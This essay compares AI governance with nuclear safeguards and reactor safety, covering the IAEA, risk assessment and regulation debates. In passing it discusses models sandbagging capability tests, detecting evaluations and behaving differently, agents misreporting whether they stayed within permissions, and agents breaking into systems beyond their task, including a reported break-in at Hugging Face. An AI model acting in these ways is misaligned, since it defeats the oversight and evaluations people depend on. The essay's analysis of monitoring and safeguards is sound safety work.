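The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, when its founding statute came into force. It promotes nuclear energy for "peace, health and prosperity" and makes sure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes (IAEA, 2022). Its inspectors made their first visit in 1962. The agency was much weaker than the one Oppenheimer's group had wanted, because it didn't own the world's uranium and couldn't stop a country from building a plant.

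Most of the IAEA's present work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Non-proliferation policy limits how many actors obtain a dangerous technology. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to use nuclear energy peacefully and to exchange equipment and knowledge. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 did not have to give theirs up, although every member promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

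In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, only ten countries have ever acquired them, and one of these, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Vermeer also reports that Atoms for Peace probably helped some countries towards a bomb, but produced many of the rules that later restrained others.

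This record is the main reason people want to copy the IAEA for AI, but it doesn't show how much of the restraint the agency caused. West Germany and Japan, for example, might have built bombs if they hadn't been able to rely on American protection. Copying the IAEA's inspections for AI without similar alliances may not produce the same restraint.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They involve five steps:

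1. A country declares its nuclear material and its facilities to the agency, including the design of each plant.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of its material, much as a bank keeps accounts of money. Staff measure what arrives, what leaves and what is in stock, and the country reports the figures.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas, so that they can tell whether anyone has moved material between their visits.
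4. During a visit, inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh items, take samples and check the seals.
5. If the country can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's Board of Governors can declare that it has broken its agreement and refer it to the UN Security Council.

The agency can do little more itself. The Security Council decides what to do next, and its five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

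In the accounting in step 2, the material unaccounted for is the opening stock plus what arrived, minus what left and the closing stock. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finishes with 590 kg, then 10 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether 10 kg matters depends on how much a country needs for a bomb. The agency's unit is the "significant quantity". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the official definition as the approximate amount of material for which one can't rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. A table from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gives a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235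 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium but at least 20% of highly enriched uranium.

The 10 kg gap is more than one significant quantity, but it may only be measurement error. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant can measure its yearly flow of 8,000 kg only to within 1%. Its accounts could then be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without anyone having taken anything, so an inspector could infer almost nothing from a gap of 10 kg.

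The problem is worse if inspectors want to avoid false accusations. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, about two-thirds of honest plants' results will fall within 80 kg of zero. To accuse an honest plant no more than 5% of the time, inspectors must ignore any gap below about 1.64 standard deviations, or 132 kg. For them to catch a real theft 95% of the time, it must exceed that threshold by the same amount. The smallest theft they could reliably detect from the accounts alone would therefore be about 263 kg, enough for 33 bombs by the agency's own measure.

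The plant could close its accounts every month instead. About 667 kg would pass through in a month, and a 1% uncertainty would be less than 7 kg, below one significant quantity. But a country could take a few kilograms each month, so inspectors must also add up the monthly results. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel, and the yearly uncertainty falls to about 23 kg. If a scale always reads 1% too high, the errors don't cancel, and the yearly uncertainty is 80 kg again.

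This is why the agency uses seals and cameras as well as accounts. Cameras can't measure how much plutonium is present, but they aren't subject to weighing errors. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats critics' argument that the official significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. If they are right, 1 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb, and the plant's 80 kg of uncertainty would amount to enough plutonium for 80 bombs.

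### The IAEA as a model for AI in 2023

When Zaidi and Dafoe published their history in 2021, the comparison mainly interested researchers. It reached a much larger audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate. Six days later he and two colleagues proposed "something like an IAEA" in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as future systems far more capable than even human-level AI, and thought AI might outperform experts in most fields within ten years.

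The agency that Altman and his colleagues proposed would oversee any AI project above a threshold, which governments could set by capability or by resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed them. Tracking the use of computing power and electricity might make this practical. Companies could adopt some of the rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them law. Smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide what an AI system may say. Altman and his colleagues also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year.

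The IAEA checks whether a country has diverted nuclear material, and leaves it to national regulators to decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run. A body that could stop a company from deploying a product would have powers well beyond the IAEA's, and would be closer to the authority that Oppenheimer's group proposed in 1946. People who supported "an IAEA for AI" in 2023 may therefore have been supporting quite different things.

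OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. Röhrlich observes that setting rules for a technology has always been partly a way to claim leadership in it, in the 1950s as much as now. The proposal could still be sincere, since its strictest rules would have applied to OpenAI itself, but OpenAI's interest is a reason to ask who would set the threshold.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. It called for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of "extinction from AI", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement treats AI and nuclear war as comparable priorities but doesn't claim that the risks have a similar structure, so it isn't an analogy and can't by itself support copying any nuclear institution.

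Even the statement's signatories understood the ranking differently. Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't expect AI to cause human extinction. He had signed because he put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

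In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. His support gave the idea official weight, although only member states could create such a body.

### Whether the danger was clear enough

Later that month the London research institute Chatham House published the most direct reply. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that nuclear weapons had been a known danger since Hiroshima, whereas nobody had hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale. They worried that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from documented harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. A year later Vermeer similarly argued that nuclear planners could describe how many warheads two countries might fire and how that would affect the climate, while accounts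 of an AI catastrophe lacked such detail.

Röhrlich offers the best reply, that it is too simple to say Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of those involved believed they couldn't prevent it, and the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as AI's does to policymakers now. The dates support her. The IAEA was founded 12 years after Hiroshima and the NPT was signed 23 years after, so overwhelming evidence of danger did not lead quickly to an agreement.

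That reply is less encouraging than it seems, because if the destruction of two cities didn't persuade governments, a signed statement about a future risk will probably persuade them even less.

The case for an AI agency would be stronger if it left out extinction. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is the amount of nuclear material needed for one bomb, and the agency would be worth having even if a nuclear war could never kill everybody. An AI agency could similarly focus on large cyberattacks or on AI that helps people make biological weapons. Its supporters would then need evidence of those dangers, which is much easier to get than evidence that AI could end humanity.

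### Whether there is a line to inspect

Klyman and Piliero raised a different objection in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024). They argued that AI lacks the clear line between peaceful and military use that nuclear energy has. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel, and they wrote that neither process has a peaceful purpose. But an AI model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

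But the line between civilian and military nuclear technology isn't as clear as they suggest. Reprocessing, or separating plutonium, began in the American weapons programme, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that scientists later found civilian uses for it, when people feared that cheap uranium would run out. Enrichment is a matter of degree. Power stations typically use uranium with 3.5% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons designers prefer 90% or more, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, anyone with enough material and skill could make a bomb from anything above 20%. Röhrlich adds that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been arguments about where the line was. Negotiators had to use law and politics as well as physics to draw it.

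AI's lack of a natural line doesn't rule out an agreement, but it is hard to find something suitable to measure. Nuclear negotiators could write an enrichment percentage into a treaty, and inspectors could test a sample against it. OpenAI's threshold of computing power is also a number, but it only separates large models from small ones, and a large model may be harmless, such as one that only forecasts the weather. A capability threshold would be more closely tied to the danger, but countries would have to agree on the tests, and developers might train their models to do badly on them.

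### Whether there is anything to count

Afina and Lewis thought the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI was physical. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is mostly software, which leaves no such traces and which anyone can copy. Klyman and Piliero pointed out that people could already download many models only one generation behind the best, and could cheaply remove a model's safety training by training it a little more.

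Material accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two places. If someone takes 8 kg from a store, the store has 8 kg less, and inspectors may notice. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. AI models lack the feature that material accounting depends on, which Bartha calls a critical disanalogy.

Supporters of an agency can reply that it should count specialised chips instead. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of these chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Mauricio Baker (2023), who argues that inspectors could make the task no harder than those they have managed in arms control if they focus on hardware and governments develop the methods early. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control computing power,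 but they doubt that much can be done once a company has trained a model and released it.

Even with this reply, the comparison holds only in part. An agency that counted chips might learn that somebody was training a very large model, but it couldn't recover a model that had leaked. The IAEA can keep checking plutonium for decades after a plant produces it. For AI, most of the useful checking would have to happen before release.

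In his RAND study, Vermeer argues that whether nuclear governance is a good model for AI depends on how AI develops. He compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none of them matches it completely. A system like the nuclear one could suit AI that threatens broad harm, is expensive to obtain, and depends on physical things inspectors can monitor. If AI becomes cheap but remains very dangerous, he thinks the voluntary limits geneticists adopted in the 1970s may be a better guide. He warns against repeating the American attempt to control encryption, in which export rules failed to stop the spread of software and knowledge.

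Vermeer's conditions are sensible but hard to apply, because a model can meet them at one time and not at another. Training a model may require a vast data centre, but a year or two later a small company may be able to train one just as capable. An agency suited to the earlier models would then have to raise its threshold and stop regulating models it had recently considered dangerous.

### Companies, secret sites and weaker agreements

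Governments owned nearly all nuclear technology in the 1940s, but companies build most AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies worldwide produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. They also doubt that governments can restrain an industry with so much money and so many reasons to look for loopholes.

The NPT partly addresses the problem of private ownership. It requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material within their territory or under their control, whoever owns it. Inspectors can visit a private company's plant because the country has promised to let them in. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend something similar when they praise the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. Private ownership is a serious obstacle only if a government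 can't or won't control its own companies.

Undeclared work is harder to deal with. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s. Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking the material it had declared. The agency responded by seeking wider access, and approved a model agreement for it in 1997. North Korea is a worse case. Quartz noted, in reply to OpenAI's proposal, that the country left the agency in 1994 and that the agency has also struggled with its budget. Inspectors had discovered a violation in North Korea but were unable to stop it, and the country tested its first bomb in 2006.

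The critics offered alternatives. Afina and Lewis preferred to have national regulators approve AI products, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and an international body collect evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Klyman and Piliero wanted countries to agree on behaviour instead of trying to control the technology. Their examples include the promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which requires each side to give advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. A similar agreement for AI might require notice of a very large training run. They also suggested sharing safety technology, as the United States did with the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

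Such agreements are easier to reach than an inspection regime, but some are easier to break. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Klyman and Piliero also mention as a possible model, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An agreement on behaviour works best when each side can see what the other does, as a captain can see an approaching ship. Governments can't observe each other's AI training runs so easily.

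### The controls that states would accept

Röhrlich's most useful point for AI is that countries adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones anyone had devised. The authority proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal report would in theory have been safer than the IAEA, but it was never created. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons because they would not have joined a treaty that disarmed them.

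People who list the differences between uranium and software can therefore miss the problem of getting countries to agree to inspections. Even a perfect way to count chips would be useless if the United States and China refused to let inspectors count them. But an imperfect method could still be worth having, as nuclear safeguards are despite the plant's 80 kg of uncertainty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes two schemes that try to win agreement by offering countries something in return. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) would share the benefits of AI with countries that regulate it and restrict supplies to those that don't. "NPT+", from Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), would allow a limited number of countries to have advanced AI, set norms for its use, and share the gains with the rest.

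Signore Galilei's June 2026 blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* similarly concludes from the Baruch Plan that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. It probably is, but the limited measures also achieved less. They slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries but did not prevent the arms race that the 1946 plans were meant to avoid, which was well under way before the IAEA existed. This history is therefore somewhat reassuring for people who mainly fear that terrorists will obtain powerful AI, but much less so for those who fear a race between the two countries that lead in AI.

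## Nuclear power as a model of safety and a warning about regulation

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency look for missing bomb material, while national regulators decide whether a power station is safe to run. The danger in a power reactor comes from heat. Its fuel contains too little uranium-235 to explode like an atomic bomb, but an hour after operators stop the chain reaction, decaying atoms in the fuel still produce about 1.5% of the reactor's full heat. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, this is 45 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing carries the heat away. Engineers call this core damage, and it becomes a public disaster if radioactive material then escapes from the building.

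Writers on AI draw conflicting lessons from how governments dealt with the dangers of nuclear power. Some want AI companies to copy the methods of reactor engineers. Others argue that safety rules crippled nuclear power and would do the same to AI. Still others doubt that governments will act on AI before it causes an accident like Chernobyl.

### Licences, barriers and inspectors

Running a power reactor in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The applicant submits a safety analysis explaining how the plant would cope with a list of accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. The applicant has to show that the plant is safe, rather than the NRC having to show that it is dangerous. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Wasil recommends the same principle for AI under the name "affirmative safety", so that developers would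 have to show that certain risks stay below limits fixed in advance.

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who retells the story of Rutherford and Szilard, also wants AI companies to prove that their most advanced systems are safe. But he concedes in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is hard to define for AI but fairly easy to define for an aircraft. One way around the problem is to ban particular behaviours. Fortune (2023) reported that Russell proposed such "red lines" that year, including a ban on systems that copy themselves. A company could test for self-copying without first defining safety in general.

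The timing of a licence matters too. A utility on Long Island spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor and finished it in the 1980s, when new rules required a plan for evacuating the surrounding area. The county refused to take part, and the plant never went into commercial service. An AI company that needed a licence only to release a model could lose the money it spent on training in the same way. According to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026), Russell wants minimum standards to apply before companies build a frontier system as well as before they release it. That would avoid the waste, but the regulator would have to judge a system that doesn't exist yet.

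Reactor designers assume that parts will fail and people will make mistakes, so they rely on several independent barriers, an approach called defence in depth. The fuel is a ceramic that traps most of the radioactive material. It sits in metal tubes inside a thick steel vessel, and a concrete containment building surrounds the vessel. The plant also has spare pumps and generators, and the authorities plan evacuations in case everything else fails.

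Most of these barriers failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. After some pumps stopped, a valve opened as designed to relieve the pressure, but it then stuck open and cooling water poured out. A light on the control panel went off, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that it had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear effect on anyone's health.

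If a developer asks an AI agent whether it has stayed within its permissions, the agent's answer is much like the panel light, because it may not match what the agent did. An independent log of the agent's network connections would be more like a sensor on the valve itself.

A valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody clearly warned their colleagues in Pennsylvania. For this reason, some of the researchers reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* want AI companies to report accidents and near misses, as nuclear plants and airlines do.

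The NRC also keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant site. They have offices there, watch routine work, and move to another plant after some years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. Some AI companies have promised to host embedded evaluators who would do a similar job.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, called for this kind of care after he left the company in 2026. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* summarises his *Atlantic* essay, which blames recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He wants redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* adds that he thinks a major loss of control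 over AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown. Robinson is a good source on how OpenAI works, but whether more layers would help depends on how they fail, which reactor engineers try to calculate.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

The method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. Engineers draw an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works. For each system they also draw a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, such as a flat battery or a closed fuel valve. They then multiply the probabilities along each path.

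Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once every ten years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If both fail, the staff have a nine in ten chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. The yearly chance of core damage from this sequence of events is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million. Engineers repeat the calculation for every sequence they can think of and add the results to get the plant's core-damage frequency.

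Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the generators fail independently. If one power cut in 1,000 comes with a flood that ruins both generators, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, which makes this path to core damage about 11 times as likely. Something similar happened at Fukushima in Japan on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. A tsunami about 14 metres high, more than twice the height its owner had prepared for, then flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

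International guidance for existing plants sets a target of no more than one core-damage event in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The world has about 440 power reactors. If each only just met the target, we should expect one event about every 23 years (440 ÷ 10,000 = 0.044 events a year).

The actual record is a little worse than the target. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the target implies two events. There have been three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. This could easily be bad luck, because three or more would occur about a third of the time if the true average were two. If we instead count melted or destroyed cores, there were five, and five or more would occur only about 5% of the time with the same average. But that calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent,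 when one tsunami caused them all.

The 15 years without core damage since 2011 are also only weak evidence that reactors have become safer. The chance of such a period would be about 52% if every reactor just met the target, and about 94% if reactors were ten times safer than that.

The 1975 study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review panel said that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Yet the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved both. So the method may be more reliable for finding a plant's weak points than for predicting how often cores will melt.

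### What an AI developer would need to know

An AI developer who wanted a figure like the core-damage frequency would first have to define the event to be counted. Core damage is a physical condition that engineers can recognise afterwards. The developer might choose something equally definite, such as an agent breaking into a computer outside its task, but the figure would then leave out many other harms.

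It would also need a unit to replace reactor-years. Tasks are an obvious choice, but companies can multiply them much faster than anyone can build reactors. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and 1 in 10,000 ends in a break-in, there are 100 break-ins a day. Each time the number of tasks doubles, the failure rate has to halve to keep the number of break-ins the same.

The developer then needs failure rates, which take many tests to estimate. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without one. That is feasible for software, but the test tasks have to resemble real ones. Unlike a valve, a model can detect that it is being tested, and Robinson warns that models are getting better at this and may behave differently outside tests.

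Reactor engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown without observing many meltdowns, because they can test valves, pumps and generators separately and combine the results. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that a modern AI model is hard to divide into parts like these. Its behaviour also changes when the developer retrains it, and it may fail in ways its designers never listed. They compare assessing its risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

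Wisakanto and colleagues therefore propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and recording the assumptions behind each estimate. Assessors trace possible harms forwards from what a system can do and backwards from the damage they want to avoid. Jackson and colleagues call this approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote their paper, so the praise isn't independent. The bands avoid false precision, but they are very wide. For 440 reactors, an annual meltdown risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per reactor would mean anything from one meltdown every 23 years to one every two years, on average.

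The hardest thing to estimate may be whether safeguards fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that developers need several safety techniques because none is dependable enough alone, and examines whether the techniques have the same weaknesses. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same attacks defeat all three. Safeguards could fail together if a company used copies of one model to do a task, check the work and watch for misuse.

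Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which can represent such connections by making the probability of one failure depend on whether another has occurred. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and experts find it hard to estimate them well. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and mostly lists open questions. Meanwhile, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

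AI is also easier to control than a reactor in one respect. A reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, whereas a computer stops when it loses power. Cutting the power helps only if the developer can find every copy of the model, and it doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as publishing stolen passwords.

### Khlaaf and Bryson on present harms and misuse

The engineer Heidy Khlaaf used to assess the safety of nuclear plants, according to DailyAI. In 2023 she criticised the comparison between AI and nuclear war and argued that reactor safety was the more useful part of nuclear history. She wanted AI companies to apply the same kind of safety engineering to the harm their systems already do, instead of focusing on hypothetical extinction.

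Khlaaf also offered a way to deal with systems that have too many uses to assess. She borrowed an idea from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A hospital, for example, can specify that a system will look for broken bones in adults' X-rays from certain machines, and then measure how often it misses a break. If the hospital starts using the system on children, the safety assessment no longer applies.

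The reactor analogy is strongest here because, within such limits, AI has the things reactor engineers rely on, which are a defined task, known failures and enough cases to count. The analogy works less well for the company that makes the underlying model, because it sells the model for uses that nobody has specified. Some present harms are also deliberate, as when a government uses AI to identify its critics, and in those cases the system may be working perfectly.

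In a 2021 blog post, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, objected to the repeated claim that "AI for good" projects would solve the problems of regulation. Even if nuclear power stations were perfectly clean and safe, she wrote, we would still have to regulate nuclear weapons and try to prevent nuclear war. In the same way, useful AI doesn't remove the need to guard against AI that invades privacy or helps a government suppress its opponents.

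She added that even good uses have dangerous by-products, just as nuclear power stations produce radioactive waste. A company that learns people's tastes to entertain them may also learn how they will vote.

Bryson's argument shows that good uses don't cancel the need for rules, but not how strict the rules should be. Because one AI model can serve both good and bad purposes, as Klyman and Piliero pointed out, a limit on the bad uses can reduce the good ones. When it does, the loss of those good uses counts against the limit.

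### Waiting for an AI Chernobyl

At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Russell told NDTV that several heads of AI companies had admitted privately that they wished they could stop. He said one of them thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell is the only source for this conversation, and he didn't name the executive. He doesn't want to wait for a disaster. He told Fortune (2026) that he went to the summit because it helps if each government understands the issue.

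The same month, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, compared AI with the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that caught fire over New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. His talk, the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), was titled "This is not the AI we were promised". He argued that commercial pressure leads companies to release products before they understand the flaws, and RNZ (2026) reports his warning that a major disaster could derail the industry.

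Russell's executive expects a disaster to bring regulation, while Wooldridge worries that it would destroy confidence in AI. The histories of airships and reactors suggest that the outcome depends on how easily people can do without the technology. Passengers gave up airships when aeroplanes were about to replace them anyway. After Chernobyl, many countries kept their reactors, partly because nothing else could quickly supply as much electricity. An AI disaster would probably end the uses that people can easily do without and lead to rules for the rest.

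flyingpenguin's blog post *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* replies sharply to Wooldridge's comparison. It argues that the disasters are already happening and that talk of one future crash hides them. Khlaaf makes a similar complaint. But the argument also helps explain why people expect a single event to matter more. Road accidents kill over a million people a year and rarely lead the news, while the 36 deaths in the Hindenburg fire helped end airship travel.

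In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared a break-in that summer by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face to Three Mile Island. He expected "a Chernobyl-type event" that year or the next, Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* reports. According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, he meant a crisis on the scale of Chernobyl, such as a cyberattack on the power supply or a week without a working financial system. He thought the world could recover. UNIAN's *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль* cites an October report by Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for a first AI disaster, which specialists expected within six to twelve months.

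The history of nuclear power doesn't quite fit these predictions, because regulation came before the accidents. The physicist Alvin Weinberg asked a Senate committee for regulation in 1945 or 1946 (RSIS, 2023). The United States had been licensing reactors for more than 20 years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Accidents led to stricter versions of existing rules and to new international agreements. Within five months of Chernobyl, countries had agreed to warn each other promptly about nuclear accidents.

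Drug regulation is a better example of basic rules that followed a disaster. In 1937 about 100 Americans died after taking a drug that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Hinton wants an AI regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, which enforces that law.

An AI accident might also be harder to learn from. Investigators knew which reactor had exploded at Chernobyl. They found that its design was unstable at low power and that the operators had switched off safety systems during a test. If a cyberattack caused a blackout, governments might argue for months about whether an AI system, a criminal or a foreign state was to blame. Companies could use that uncertainty to resist new rules.

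An accident can also lead to bad rules. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fuel, so electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then heated their homes less, and that the extra deaths from cold outnumbered the deaths from the accident. Governments can avoid choosing rules in a panic by preparing them beforehand.

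Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) argues that AI companies are hostages of one another because one company's recklessness pushes the others to follow. It proposes the nuclear industry as a model of self-regulation. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect each plant and shares its ratings with the companies' chief executives. A bad rating embarrasses a chief executive in front of the others and can raise the plant's insurance costs.

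But the institute works alongside the NRC, which can close a plant. At the White House in September 2026, American AI companies committed to internal controls and outside analysts, which The Straits Times describes as self-regulation in place of government rules. Most utilities also don't compete for the same customers, so they have little to lose by sharing safety methods. AI companies do compete, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a model works.

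### Whether regulation stifled nuclear power

The investor Marc Andreessen draws the opposite lesson. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he claims that people invented the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should not be used until it seems safe, to stop civilian nuclear power. He calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and says that slowing AI will also lead to deaths. His history of the principle is doubtful, since scholars usually trace it to German clean-air policy in the 1970s. Complaints about nuclear rules are older. In 1955, two years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, the atomic energy commissioner Willard Libby feared that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

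The evidence on safety supports Andreessen. Our World in Data has estimated deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. An opinion article in Gizmodo says that nuclear energy is over 600 times safer than oil, which matches these estimates. Using the World Health Organization's estimate of up to 4,000 cancer deaths from Chernobyl would roughly double the nuclear figure, but it would still be hundreds of times lower than coal's. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels,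 so any rules that kept countries burning coal probably caused deaths.

The table doesn't show that the rules were unnecessary, because it covers reactors that had licences, inspectors and containment buildings. Chernobyl's reactor had no containment building of the Western kind. The argument is also hard to transfer to AI. A new reactor can replace a coal plant that kills a known number of people each year. Delaying an AI system might delay a medical discovery, but nobody can yet estimate that loss as well. The nuclear figures also come from decades of operation, including the worst accidents so far, while the AI harms that worry Russell and Hinton most haven't happened.

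Andreessen's argument also depends on regulation having made nuclear power expensive. In a 2020 study of American plants in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of this. At recent plants, workers completed as little as a thirteenth of the work the industry had expected. Regulation did contribute to the soft costs, since some of the supervision served to document that the work met the rules.

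In 1981, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff had attributed more of the extra cost to regulation. He argued that regulators tightened standards because, as the number of reactors grew, each one had to become safer to keep the total number of accidents steady. His explanation suggests that some of the extra cost paid for safer reactors. AI regulators would face the same pressure as the number of AI agents grows.

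Changing the rules during construction was especially expensive. Suppose a utility borrows $5 billion at 8% interest and repays nothing until the plant opens. After six years it owes about $7.9 billion. If new rules force it to redo some work and the plant takes ten years, it owes about $10.8 billion, not counting the cost of the extra work. An AI company also loses money when it has to wait, because rivals may overtake its model. Governments could reduce this cost by announcing the tests before training begins.

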